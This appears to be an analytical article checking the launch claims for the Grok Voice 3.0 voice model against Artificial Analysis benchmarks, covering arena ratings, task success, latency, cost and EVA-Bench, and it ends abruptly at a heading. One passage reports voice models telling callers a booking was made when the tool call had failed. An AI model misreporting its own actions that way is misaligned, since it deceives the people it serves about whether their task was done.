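On the day Grok Voice 3.0 launched, GPT-Live-1 had a higher score on τ-Voice, the part of the index built around customer support calls. By that measure, SpaceXSI was wrong to open its October announcement by saying that Grok Voice 3.0 "sets a new record for resolving customer support calls".

The announcement's own discussion of τ-Voice seems to have been more modest. *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report that follows the announcement closely, describes Grok's 71.6% as level with GPT-Live-1, with 40% lower latency. "Level" is a reasonable description of a gap this small, but a tie for first place is a record only for Grok, not for the benchmark.

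SpaceXSI may have meant Task Success Rate, which tests something similar with human callers. Grok Voice 3.0 leads SpaceXSI's launch table on that measure, but its 94.8% is only 0.2 points above Grok Voice 2.0's score.

Starlink's call figures don't show a record either. The 70% resolution rate in the October announcement is no higher than the one xAI claimed for support calls in April, with a model two generations older. In August, xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026) put "voice containment" at 60%. In call centres, containment usually means the share of calls that never reach a human. The company may have counted different calls each time, however. The share of sales calls ending in a purchase did rise between April and October, from one in five to one in four.

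## Live calls with human participants: preference and task success

The Speech Agent Arena uses calls with paid human participants instead of τ-Voice's simulated customer. It supplies two of the index's four scores, caller preference and task success, and Grok Voice 3.0 beat both rivals on each. Its preference rating, based on callers' votes, was 1070, compared with 1048 for GPT-Live-1 and 990 for Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. It completed 94.8% of eligible tasks, compared with 87.4% for GPT-Live-1 and 89.1% for Gemini. The lead in task success is probably real, but the October votes alone were too close to separate Grok from GPT-Live-1.

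### One round of the arena

The arena has 35 scenarios. In 15 of them, the model has to use tools to complete a task, such as ordering two different pizzas and a side for under $45 including delivery. In the other 20, it only has to answer questions using information in its prompt, such as a pool's Sunday hours or the price of a beginners' yoga class.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes one scenario in full. The participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient booking her first dental check-up. Her card lists her date of birth, phone number and member number. She has to give the member number, ask for Tuesday at 9:30am, accept the earliest available morning if that slot has gone, and get the receptionist to read the booking back.

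The model plays Alex, the receptionist at Brightwater Dental. It must confirm a new patient's registration before booking and must never double-book or guess a fact it could look up. It has six tools, including ones for finding an account, checking free slots and booking a slot. It can refer a request to a supervisor, and it may hang up only once the caller has clearly finished. Four demonstration recordings of this call, each with a different system, last between 2 minutes 12 seconds and 3 minutes 10 seconds.

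The participant then makes the same call to a second unidentified model and has to choose between the two, with no option for a tie. They also answer diagnostic questions, which Artificial Analysis keeps separate from the vote.

Unlike τ-Voice's simulated customer, the human participants can hear how the model sounds. But they are acting out assigned tasks, so they don't face the consequences of a failed call. The person playing Joanne Mitchell, for example, doesn't actually need the clinic appointment on Tuesday.

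### How votes become ratings

Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each voice model a single number for how much callers like it. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected share of votes for the first is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of votes against a model with an equal rating, and 64% if it leads by 100 points. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that never faced each other. If callers choose Grok over a third model more often than they choose Gemini over that same model, this raises Grok's rating relative to Gemini's.

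Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 50 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1000. As a result, if GPT-Realtime-1.5 starts losing more of its match-ups, the other models' ratings go up even though none of them has improved.

By this formula, Grok's 22-point lead over GPT-Live-1 means about 53% of callers would prefer Grok. Its 80-point lead over Gemini means about 61% would. About 58% would prefer the new model to Grok Voice 2.0, which scored 1011.

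### How firm the preference lead is

SpaceXSI's launch table has no sample sizes or intervals for these ratings. Artificial Analysis publishes a model's results once the model has appeared in 100 calls and its 95% interval is within ±75 points, so the October ratings could in principle rest on fairly few votes.

In September, 19 of the 21 systems on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* had between 648 and 816 calls each, with intervals of about 28 points either way. The other two had fewer than 200 calls and intervals of about 40 points.

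For two models with typical intervals, the margin of error on the difference between their ratings is roughly 28 to 40 points, depending on how much of the error the ratings share. Grok's 80-point lead over Gemini is well above that margin, but its 22-point lead over GPT-Live-1 is below it, so the October votes don't show whether callers prefer Grok or GPT-Live-1. Telling a 53% share from an even split by direct votes alone would take nearly 1,000 rounds between the same two models.

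Later votes were kinder to Grok. The table compares October with early December, when Artificial Analysis also listed several cheaper Google models.

| Model | Elo, October | Elo, early December | Task success, October | Task success, early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1070 | 1062 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 1048 | 984 | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 990 | 927 | 89.1% | 86.0% |
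| Gemini 3.8 Live | – | 1063 | – | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | – | 1063 | – | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | – | 1078 | – | 74.1% |

Grok's lead over GPT-Live-1 had grown to 78 points, equivalent to winning about 61% of votes between the two. That is too large to attribute to chance if the intervals are still the usual size. Most older models held steady or rose during November, so a shift in the whole scale doesn't explain why GPT-Live-1 and Extended Thinking fell. Their October ratings may have been based on fewer votes and been high by chance. These falls don't affect the preference part of the index, because Artificial Analysis uses the rating a model had when it first qualified for publication.

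### Cheaper Google models that callers like as much

The December ratings also put three cheaper Google models level with Grok or slightly above it. The largest difference is 16 points, well within the margin, so Grok is among the best-liked models in the arena but has no clear lead.

Of the three, Gemini 3.8 Live stands out because it also matches Grok on task success, with 94.6%. A business that judged only by the arena would have no reason to pay more for Grok. The two models differ more on the tests without human callers, especially the older version of τ-Voice, on which Gemini 3.8 Live scored only 30.1%. This is probably because the arena's tasks are much easier. Booking a check-up takes a lookup, a search for free slots and one booking, whereas τ-Voice callers often need several changes made in the right order under a strict policy.

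The Extended Thinking version of Gemini 3.8 Live, which SpaceXSI used in its comparison, rates 136 points below the plain version. That gap implies that about 69% of callers would prefer the plain version, which is also cheaper and completes more of the tasks. The extra reasoning helps Google's model a lot on τ-Voice, but it seems not to help on simple phone calls and may make them worse.

It's not obvious why callers preferred some models to others, but in the conversations it reviewed, Artificial Analysis found that the best-liked models tended to reply quickly, sound natural and make fewer strange noises. Models that started speaking sooner also tended to get higher ratings. In August, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal effort had the highest rating, 1046, and took 0.96 seconds to start speaking, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus had the lowest, 699, and took 1.54 seconds.

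But the same Google model at high effort takes 2.99 seconds and still came second in August. Those timings are from the Big Bench Audio puzzles. A model that needs three seconds for a logic puzzle may need far less to find a pool's opening hours. Puzzle speed doesn't explain much about Extended Thinking either, since it starts only 0.17 seconds later than the plain version. Callers may dislike hearing a model talk while it works. The participants' diagnostic answers might settle this, but the leaderboard doesn't include them.

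### How Artificial Analysis decides whether a task got done

Task Success Rate covers only the 15 scenarios with tools. Two AI judges assess each call from its transcript, and Artificial Analysis publishes the judges' instructions.

The first judge decides whether the participant followed the scenario closely enough for the call to count. A call doesn't count if the participant did something that changed the action the model should have taken. If the person playing Joanne Mitchell forgets to ask for the booking to be read back, the call still counts, because the correct booking is the same either way. If she accepts Tuesday afternoon, she breaks the mornings-only rule on her card, and the call doesn't count even if the model booked exactly what she asked for. Calls with missing or contradictory records are also excluded.

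The second judge gets the remaining calls along with a log of every tool call. The model passes only if it took every required final action with the right tool and details, and took no extra ones. It can still pass if it books Wednesday after its first attempt fails, but not if it books both Tuesday and Wednesday. Mistakes in earlier lookups don't matter if the booking is right.

The judge compares the booking with what the participant said on the call and ignores the spelling on the card. A model that writes "Joann" for "Joanne" can still pass, unless the participant spelled the name out. This is less strict than τ-Voice, where mishearing a spelled name was one of the most common causes of failure.

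Excluding calls that the participant spoiled makes sense, since a model shouldn't lose points for a caller's mistake. But a confusing or slow model might lead people to give up before they ask for anything, and its score would then leave out some of its worst calls. The instructions partly prevent this by still counting calls in which the model misunderstood the participant or hung up too early.

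Artificial Analysis seems to exclude few calls. If every scenario comes up equally often, 43% of calls should involve tools. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had 648 calls in September, so about 278 should have involved tools, and its published interval implies about 285 eligible calls. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal effort, the same calculation gives 329 calls with tools and about 300 eligible ones. These are rough estimates because Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the number of exclusions or how often each scenario comes up.

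### The interval on a success rate

Artificial Analysis gives each success rate a 95% Wilson interval. This suits scores near 100% better than the simple formula used earlier for Big Bench Audio, which can produce an upper limit above 100%. With p as the share of successes, n as the number of eligible calls and z = 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Think Fast 2.0's September score of 94.7%, for example, came from 270 successes in 285 calls, so z²/n is 0.0135. The centre of the interval is (0.9474 + 0.0067) / 1.0135, or 94.1%, and the spread is 0.0268 / 1.0135, or 2.6 points. The interval therefore runs from 91.5% to 96.8%, matching the one Artificial Analysis published. It extends further below the score than above it, as expected for a score close to 100%.

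The October models' sample sizes are missing here as well. If each had about 285 eligible calls, Grok's 7.4-point lead over GPT-Live-1 would have a margin of error of 4.6 points, and its 5.7-point lead over Gemini a margin of 4.4, so both leads would be statistically significant. The lead over GPT-Live-1 would stay significant down to about 110 eligible calls per model, and the lead over Gemini down to about 175. A model with only the minimum 100 calls would have about 43 calls with tools, too few for either lead to be significant.

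Grok's task success lead in October is therefore likely but not certain. The December figures support it, since Grok was still ahead by 6.5 and 8.8 points and had the highest success rate on the leaderboard. Based on the October scores, Grok fails about one eligible task in 19, GPT-Live-1 about one in 8 and Extended Thinking about one in 9.

Grok Voice 3.0 improved on Grok Voice 2.0 in the arena because callers liked it more. Grok Voice 2.0 had already reached 94.6% on task success, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

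### Why GPT-Live-1 does worse here than on τ-Voice

GPT-Live-1 had the highest τ-Voice score of the three models but the lowest task success rate in the arena, although both tests involve a voice agent using tools to serve a caller. It may not have delegated the arena tasks, which is also the most likely explanation for its low Big Bench Audio score. The methodology doesn't mention an instruction to delegate in the arena, and a short booking might not seem hard enough to delegate.

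The choice of backend makes little difference to the arena result. GPT-Live-1 completed 90.2% of tasks in early December with Sol at low effort, against 88.3% with Astra at medium effort. The weaker setup did slightly better, but the difference is within the margin of error. This is consistent with the voice model handling many of these calls itself. The tasks may also be simple enough for either backend, with failures coming from elsewhere, such as misheard details.

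### Calls that people liked and models failed

In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (24 August 2026), the model callers liked best was also one of the less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal effort had the highest preference rating, 1046, but completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest task success rate, 94.7%, but ranked ninth on preference with a rating of 908. These ratings imply that 69% of callers would choose the Gemini model over the Grok model, which failed about a fifth as often.

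Part of the explanation is that callers can't always tell when a task has failed. Artificial Analysis found that some conversations sounded as though the model had completed the action when the tool call had not succeeded. In the dental scenario, the participant asks to hear the booking read back, and a model can say "Tuesday at 9:30" without having booked anything. The participant never sees the log, so has no reason to vote against the model. In its guide to testing voice agents, OpenAI uses the example of a restaurant booking, which an agent should confirm only after the tool has succeeded.

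The mix of scenarios also affects the overall rating. More than half of the scenarios have no tools, so they don't test whether a model can make a booking. A model with a pleasant voice could earn a high overall rating largely by answering simple questions, such as those about yoga classes. Artificial Analysis calculates separate ratings for scenarios with and without tools, and the ratings with tools would be more useful to a business that takes bookings.

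Across the 21 systems on the September leaderboard, preference and task success were only weakly correlated, at about 0.28, where 0 would mean they are unrelated and 1 that they rise together perfectly. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* reports that, in a separate test of 20 systems, agents that were better at completing tasks tended to give callers a worse experience. The arena doesn't show that trade-off. Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live were near the top on both preference and task success in early December, so a model can evidently do well on both.

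The weak correlation between preference and task success is a good reason to score them separately, as the index does. Giving them equal weight is harder to defend for a business whose callers want something done, because booking a caller's appointment matters more than whether the call sounds slightly stiff.

### Cascaded systems in the arena

The arena also includes cascaded systems, which the index leaves out. Artificial Analysis runs each with its maker's default components or requested setup. The best of them in September, ElevenLabs Agents, came fifth on preference with 937 and third on task success with 90.5%. It scored slightly higher on both than GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort, a speech-to-speech model that had led the index in June. Both differences could be due to chance, but the older cascaded design was clearly competitive on short calls.

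ElevenLabs' result is weak evidence about cascaded systems in general. Deepgram's cascaded system completed 73.7% of tasks and Inworld's 69.9%, so the quality of the parts seems to matter more than the design. It's also unclear which parts produced ElevenLabs' result, because the August announcement lists GPT-4o Mini as its text model, while the leaderboard notes list Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Grok Voice 2.0's two ratings

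Grok Voice 2.0 and Think Fast 2.0 are almost certainly the same model under two names, yet SpaceXSI's October table lists Grok Voice 2.0 at 1011, 103 points above Think Fast 2.0's September rating. A gap that large would be less surprising between two different models.

The clearest evidence is a recording in Artificial Analysis' overview of the arena, a demonstration of the dental call by "Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 High" that lasts 3 minutes 10 seconds. A Chinese edition, *Speech Agent Arena 概览*, labels a recording of the same scenario and length "Grok Voice 2.0".

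*马斯克发Grok新模型！登智能体测评榜首，比OpenAI家便宜一半* (江, 2026) reported an index score of 82.9 for Think Fast 2.0 in July, when the index had only three components. Averaging Think Fast 2.0's τ-Voice score with Grok Voice 2.0's October results on the other two components also gives 82.9. The task success rates barely differ, at 94.6% and 94.7%.

Part of the 103-point rise comes from a shift in the scale. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜* shows that, by November, all 14 other models from the September leaderboard whose scores weren't fixed at 1000 had gained points, with a median gain of about 41. That would happen if GPT-Realtime-1.5, the model fixed at 1000, had begun to lose more often.

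A gap of about 60 points remains, which means the October version would win about 59% of votes against the September one. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between two separate sets of votes. SpaceXSI may have improved how the model sounds without changing how it reasons. Artificial Analysis may instead have retested the model with different settings, since the word "High" disappeared from the model's name.

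One small sign of a retest is that Grok's task success rate moved by 0.1 points between September and November, while the rates of all 15 older models that appear in both months stayed exactly the same. New calls could have caused the change, but so could a correction to a single old call.

Whatever the cause, the September and October ratings shouldn't be mixed. Grok Voice 3.0 gained 59 points on its predecessor's rating of 1011. Using the predecessor's other rating, 908, would make the gain look like 162 points, enough to win 72% of votes between the two models.

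### Private scenarios

Artificial Analysis keeps every scenario except the dental one private so that developers can't train their models to do well on them. This is a sensible precaution that Big Bench Audio lacks.

The scenarios are less secret from the companies being ranked than from everyone else, though, because a model has to receive the scenario's prompt and tools to take part in a call. For most of these models, that means sending them to the developer's servers. A developer that wanted to recognise the test traffic could probably do so after a few hundred calls about the same clinic and the same pizzas. There is no evidence that any company has done this.

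Artificial Analysis doesn't publish participants' recordings or transcripts, which protects their privacy but prevents outsiders from checking the AI judges' verdicts. It also doesn't report in its methodology how often the judges agree with human reviewers. If a judge wrongly failed one call in 50, a model near the top would lose about two points, which is more than the gap between Grok and Gemini 3.8 Live but less than Grok's lead over GPT-Live-1.

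The prompts and the judges' instructions can also change, and readers who can't see the scenarios can't tell whether a model's score moved because the test changed. Artificial Analysis could reduce these problems without revealing the current test. It could publish old scenarios as it replaces them, the number of calls excluded for each model, and the results of a human check on a sample of the judges' verdicts.

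## Turn-taking, speed, cost and an outside test

In its launch announcement, SpaceXSI also promised "class-leading latency at under one second" and a lower cost than "other frontier models", neither of which the index covers. Grok Voice 3.0 does start speaking sooner than GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, and it beat both on Full Duplex Bench, a test of pauses and interruptions. It costs less than the two OpenAI models that SpaceXSI chose for its comparison, but more than Google's model.

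The table uses the early December edition of Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The Full Duplex Bench scores of the three models in the October comparison haven't changed since the launch.

| Model and setting | Full Duplex Bench | Seconds to first audio | Cost per hour of input audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 97.0% | 0.81 | $4.80 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 94.9% | 1.34 | $5.83 |
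| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 97.3% | 1.24 | $4.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 91.9% | 1.35 | $3.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 1.18 | $0.84 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 94.5% | 0.39 | $4.15 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 95.7% | 1.21 | $10.75 |

### Pauses, interruptions and listening noises

Full Duplex Bench plays short clips of speech to a model and checks whether it talks or stays quiet at the right moments. Artificial Analysis uses four measures from two versions of the test:

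- **Pause handling:** the speaker stops briefly in the middle of a thought, and the model should wait.
- **Turn-taking:** the speaker has finished, and the model should reply.
- **Interruptions:** the speaker cuts in with a question or a new topic, and the model should respond to it.
- **Listening noises:** the speaker says something like "mm-hmm" or "yeah" while the model is talking, and the model should carry on.

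A model needs all four skills because it could do well on any one of them by doing badly on others. A model that never spoke would get a perfect score for pauses and zero for turn-taking. One that stopped at every sound would never talk over an interruption, but it would also stop whenever a caller murmured agreement. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of split among five voice systems, with some reacting quickly to whatever the user did and others filtering out overlapping sounds and continuing to talk.

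Their version also tests what happens when the user talks to someone else or another voice can be heard in the background. Artificial Analysis leaves out both situations, although they are common on real phone calls.

The test is small enough that Grok's 2.1-point lead over GPT-Live-1 could be due to chance. *DiffuPlex* (2026), a paper about a different voice model, lists 353 clips for pauses, 119 for turn-taking, 200 for interruptions and 98 for listening noises. If Artificial Analysis uses all of them and weights the four measures equally, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.2 points, and a difference of eight listening-noise clips would be enough to produce the lead. Grok's 5.1-point lead over Extended Thinking is well outside the margin.

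GPT-Live-1's other entry is another reason to give little weight to Grok's lead over OpenAI. With Sol as the backend instead of Astra, GPT-Live-1 scores 97.3%, slightly above Grok. Both entries use the same voice model, and the backend shouldn't affect whether it waits through a pause. The backend could affect how well the model answers an interruption, but then the stronger backend should help. Most of the 2.4-point difference between the entries is probably noise, and Grok's lead over the Astra entry is smaller than that.

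Grok ranked fifth of 36 models on this test in early December. StepAudio 3 Realtime was first with 98.9%.

These scores may also be a poor guide to real conversations. GPT-Realtime-1.5, an older OpenAI model, scores 95.7%, slightly more than GPT-Live-1 with Astra. Yet GPT-Live-1 interrupted Speak's language learners far less often than earlier systems did. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) lists the weaknesses of the original test, which covers a single turn, is mostly in English and uses a fixed set of clips. A recorded speaker can't get annoyed, repeat a question or slow down, so the test misses much of what happens after a model gets the timing wrong.

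Votes in the Speech Agent Arena also don't match these scores well. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gets 72.3% on Full Duplex Bench at minimal effort, but in early December it had the highest preference rating in the arena, 1078. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus gets 98.4% and had a rating of 844. Arena participants follow a card, so they may rarely interrupt or murmur agreement while the model speaks, in which case its worst turn-taking faults wouldn't show. Or they may care more about other things. Either way, Artificial Analysis lost little when it dropped Full Duplex Bench from the index in August.

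### How soon the model starts talking

Time to first audio is the average delay between the end of a request and the first sound of the reply. Artificial Analysis measures it on the Big Bench Audio questions. Grok takes 0.81 seconds, about half a second less than either rival in the October comparison, so SpaceXSI's claim of "under one second" is accurate.

Whether Grok's speed is "class-leading" depends on which models it is compared with. In early December, five other models with an index score started responding sooner: Gemini 4 Live, two models from Phonic and two from ElevenLabs. The Google and Phonic models entered the ranking after Grok's launch, so they don't count against SpaceXSI's October claim. Grok's own predecessor does, because 江 reported in July that Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, which is almost certainly Grok Voice 2.0, took 0.70 seconds. The new model seems to be a tenth of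 a second slower in exchange for better answers, which most callers would accept.

SpaceXSI also claimed about 40% lower latency than GPT-Live-1 in connection with τ-Voice, the simulated customer-service test. Riley took this to mean that Grok reached its first audio 40% sooner on that test. 杨, who follows the announcement closely, only lists the latency figure next to the τ-Voice score and calls the result a new balance between intelligence and speed. The drop from 1.34 to 0.81 seconds on the spoken puzzles is also 40%, so SpaceXSI probably combined the τ-Voice score with the timing from the puzzles.

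If so, the 40% figure is correct for puzzles but hasn't been tested on support calls, where it could be very different. In a support call, the model often has to look something up before it can say anything useful, and GPT-Live-1 may have to wait for its backend. It can keep talking while it waits, so its first audio could come early even when its answer comes late.

Gemini 4 Live starts speaking in 0.39 seconds, less than half of Grok's time. McNeal reports Google's claim that this is over three times faster than Gemini 3.8 Live. But Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Live opens 95% of its answers with a phrase such as "Let me...", and time to first audio is measured to the first sound, whatever the model is saying.

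If the opening phrase lasts a second and a half, the caller starts hearing the answer after 1.9 seconds at the earliest. A model that stays silent for 0.81 seconds and then answers directly gets there about a second sooner, despite its worse score.

An opener isn't necessarily a trick, since it tells the caller that the line is still open, as when a person on the phone says "let me have a look." But it separates the end of the silence from the start of the answer, and a single response time doesn't distinguish the two. Timing the first word of the answer would, although somebody would have to decide where the opener ends. SpaceXSI gave no figure for how often Grok uses openers, so Grok's 0.81 seconds could include some too.

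The length of the whole call may matter more than either. Of the four demonstration recordings of the arena's dental booking, the one with Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 is the longest, despite the model's 0.70-second start. It runs 58 seconds longer than the shortest. One call per system proves very little, but a difference of half a second per reply would add up to far less than 58 seconds in a call of about three minutes. Extra questions, long confirmations and repeated details can easily use up the time that a fast start saves.

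### What the models cost

Companies charge for voice models in different ways, which makes their prices hard to compare. Grok costs a flat eight cents a minute, or $4.80 an hour. Many other models have separate rates for audio input and output, so a model that gives longer answers costs more.

Artificial Analysis gets around this with a cost per hour of input audio, based on a sample of Big Bench Audio questions. The figure appears to be the total bill for the sample divided by the hours of questions played. List prices alone can't explain the differences between models. GPT-Realtime-1.5 and GPT-Realtime-2 both list at $1.15 per hour of audio in and $4.61 per hour out, but GPT-Realtime-1.5 costs $11.44 per hour of questions and GPT-Realtime-2, at high effort, costs $4.14.

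By this measure Grok is 18% cheaper than GPT-Live-1 with Astra and less than half the price of GPT-Realtime-2.1. According to 杨, these are the two models in SpaceXSI's cost comparison. Extended Thinking, the Google model in SpaceXSI's benchmark table, costs $3.50 an hour, 27% less than Grok. Plain Gemini 3.8 Live costs $0.84, less than a fifth of Grok's price. GPT-Live-1 with Sol is also cheaper than Grok.

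Grok costs less than some "other frontier models" but not all of them, unless Google's prices were much higher in October than in December.

Riley gives SpaceXSI's comparison in cents per task: about 2.5 for Grok, 3 for GPT-Live-1 and 5.5 for GPT-Realtime-2.1. These are probably the hourly costs converted rather than a second measurement, because at each model's hourly cost they all work out at between 18 and 19 seconds of audio per question. The same conversion gives about 1.8 cents for Extended Thinking and 0.4 cents for plain Gemini 3.8 Live, neither of which appears in Riley's comparison.

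The puzzles may be a poor guide to the price of a phone call. A puzzle has one question and one answer, whereas in a real call both sides talk and the model has to keep track of what they have said. Grok's $4.80 is its list price for an hour. If SpaceXSI bills for the full length of the call, including silence, a three-minute booking costs 24 cents. Tool calls may add a small amount. The April version of the model had a separate charge of $5 per 1,000 tool calls, or half a cent each, according to Doolpa.

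GPT-Live-1's cost depends on how often the voice model uses its backend. The $1.36 difference between Astra and Sol suggests that it does so for at least some of the puzzles, since an unused backend shouldn't add to the cost. On support calls, where Artificial Analysis now tells it to delegate, it would presumably use Astra more and cost more. Grok's price advantage over OpenAI could therefore be larger on the calls that businesses care about than on the puzzles. Its price disadvantage against Google might shrink, because Extended Thinking does more work on complicated requests, but there are no published figures to check this.

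SpaceXSI's remaining price claim, that Grok Voice 3.0 costs the same as its predecessor, is true. The price rose one version earlier, from $3.00 to $4.80 an hour.

### EVA-Bench, the test from ServiceNow

The launch also included a result from outside Artificial Analysis. Grok Voice 3.0 scored 74% for accuracy on EVA-Bench, an open-source test from ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company IT and customer service. SpaceXSI described this as the highest accuracy on the test.

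*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated calls much like those in τ-Voice. Its 213 scenarios cover airline customer service, human resources in healthcare, and company IT support. A decision tree determines what the caller accepts or refuses, so each scenario has one correct outcome.

A call must meet three conditions to pass on accuracy. The final state of the database must be exactly right. An AI judge must find that the system followed its instructions and didn't make things up. A second judge, which listens to the audio, must find that the system said names, codes and amounts correctly. τ-Voice has no equivalent of this last check, so a system that books the right flight but reads out the wrong confirmation code can pass τ-Voice but should fail this test.

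A call passes on experience only if the system replies at the right time, moves the conversation forward without repeating itself, and keeps its answers short enough to follow by ear. A call can fail on experience even if the caller got what they wanted.

Together, these conditions make the test much stricter than one that checks only task completion. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the right state in 74% of its calls but passed on accuracy in only 47%. None of the 12 systems in the paper passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and experience.

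To limit errors in the test itself, Bogavelli and colleagues used automatic checks to discard calls in which the simulated caller departed from its brief. In a check of four systems, this led to a rerun for 12% of calls. The researchers also compared the AI judges with human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges agreed with people at 0.78 to 0.85, about as well as people agreed with one another.

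In its March article on Hugging Face, ServiceNow warned that AI judges can favour certain styles of answer. It also warned that the caller's voice comes from a single provider and may suit some speech recognisers better than others.

How good is 74%? The best published comparison is a snapshot of the leaderboard from 23 July in ServiceNow's *NOWAI-Bench*.

| System | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
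| ElevenLabs cascaded system with GPT-5.4 | 67% | 62–72% |
| Cascaded system with Universal 3.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 60% | 55–65% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 59% | 54–64% |

On EVA-Bench, Grok Voice 3.0 scores 15 points above the April version of Grok, far more than chance would produce. Artificial Analysis found a gain of almost 20 points between the same two models on τ-Voice. The EVA-Bench result is most useful as confirmation, from a second tester using different scenarios and callers, that Grok has become much better at this kind of work.

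The 7-point lead over July's best system, a cascaded one from ElevenLabs, is less certain. If Grok's confidence interval is as wide as the others, the margin of error on the gap is also about 7 points. In July, the older cascaded design was still ahead of every speech-to-speech model on accuracy. Another ElevenLabs cascaded system led on experience with 82%, against 57% for the April version of Grok.

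The July snapshot came before OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers and before Google released Gemini 3.8 Live, and Riley gives no EVA-Bench score for either of these October rivals. The 74% therefore can't support a claim that Grok is better than them.

Riley also reports that no model beat Grok when ServiceNow's test combined accuracy and experience. This is harder to assess, because he doesn't give Grok's experience score and the paper reports the two results separately. Grok could lead a combined ranking with a high accuracy score and an ordinary experience score.

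ServiceNow endorsed the model at launch. Nitin Aggarwal, a senior director of product management there, praised its "top accuracy" and "natural, responsive conversation". The endorsement helps both companies, since ServiceNow has an interest in making its test better known, but that doesn't make the score wrong.

Grok's 74% success rate is an average over separate attempts. Bogavelli and colleagues estimate how often a system would succeed five times in a row on the same scenario by averaging p⁵ across all scenarios, where p is the system's success rate on each one. A system with a 74% success rate on every scenario would manage five in a row only 22% of the time, while one that always passed 74% of the scenarios and always failed the rest would do so 74% of the time. Grok must be somewhere between the two. A business would much prefer failures to be confined to the same scenarios, because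 it could send those requests straight to a person.

Grok's 74% may not hold in other languages, because it comes from earlier EVA-Bench scenarios, which were in English. In December ServiceNow extended the benchmark to nine languages and tested six voice systems. Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026) reports that accuracy in the other languages averaged 17 points lower than in English. The drop was 6 points in German and 35 in Japanese.

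### Starlink and Tesla

SpaceXSI's evidence from real use comes from two companies that Elon Musk runs. SpaceXSI says Grok Voice takes calls in several languages at Starlink, where a single agent built on the new model can check a customer's identity, troubleshoot equipment, issue a refund and send a replacement.

No outside tester has confirmed that Grok resolves about 70% of Starlink's 20,000 daily calls without a person. The figure depends on what SpaceXSI counts as resolved, which could include calls where the caller gave up and hung up. SpaceXSI published the figure on the day it released Grok Voice 3.0, so unless Starlink had been using the model well before then, most of the calls counted must have gone to older versions.

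Tesla accounts for far more conversations than Starlink, millions a day by the company's count, so Starlink's share is about 1% or less. Drivers can make simple requests about calendars and email, and they can order coffee or book dinner through Grok Bot, SpaceXSI's assistant for longer errands. Tesla's volume is good evidence that the system can handle heavy traffic but weak evidence about customer support, since a driver who asks for the next appointment doesn't need the model to verify an account or apply a refund policy.

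## How the four scores combine and how firm the lead was

In October, Grok Voice 3.0 led the index by 3.7 points over GPT-Live-1 and 4.3 over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. Both leads are larger than the likely sampling error of roughly 2 to 3 points. Grok stays ahead of Google's model whatever weights the four scores get. Its lead over OpenAI's model is less secure, because more than half of that lead comes from the spoken reasoning questions, and without them the two models are too close to rank.

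### From a rating to a score out of 100

Three of the four scores are already percentages. The fourth, caller preference, is an Elo rating, so Artificial Analysis converts it to an Arena Score:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo)/400))

This is the usual Elo formula for the expected share of votes against an imaginary opponent rated 800. Grok's rating of 1070 is 270 points higher, so the formula gives 100 / (1 + 10^(−270/400)) = 82.6. About 83% of callers would therefore prefer Grok to that opponent. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime had about the same rating as the imaginary opponent, with 799 in September.

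Riley gives the τ-Voice scores for Grok and GPT-Live-1, and Artificial Analysis lists Gemini's. Combining these scores with the figures in SpaceXSI's launch table reproduces all three published totals.

| | Grok Voice 3.0 | GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 98.5 | 90.1 | 97.7 |
| τ-Voice | 71.6 | 74.5 | 68.6 |
| Arena Score (Elo) | 82.6 (1070) | 80.7 (1048) | 74.9 (990) |
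| Task Success Rate | 94.8 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Sum | 347.5 | 332.7 | 330.3 |
| Index (sum ÷ 4) | 86.9 | 83.2 | 82.6 |

The conversion shrinks the differences between the highest-rated models. Near a rating of 800, it takes about 7 Elo points to gain one point of Arena Score, but near Grok's rating it takes 12. Artificial Analysis set the imaginary opponent's rating at 800, which slightly reduced Grok's overall lead. At 1000, the lead would have been 4.0 points over GPT-Live-1 and 5.2 over Gemini.

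### Frozen ratings

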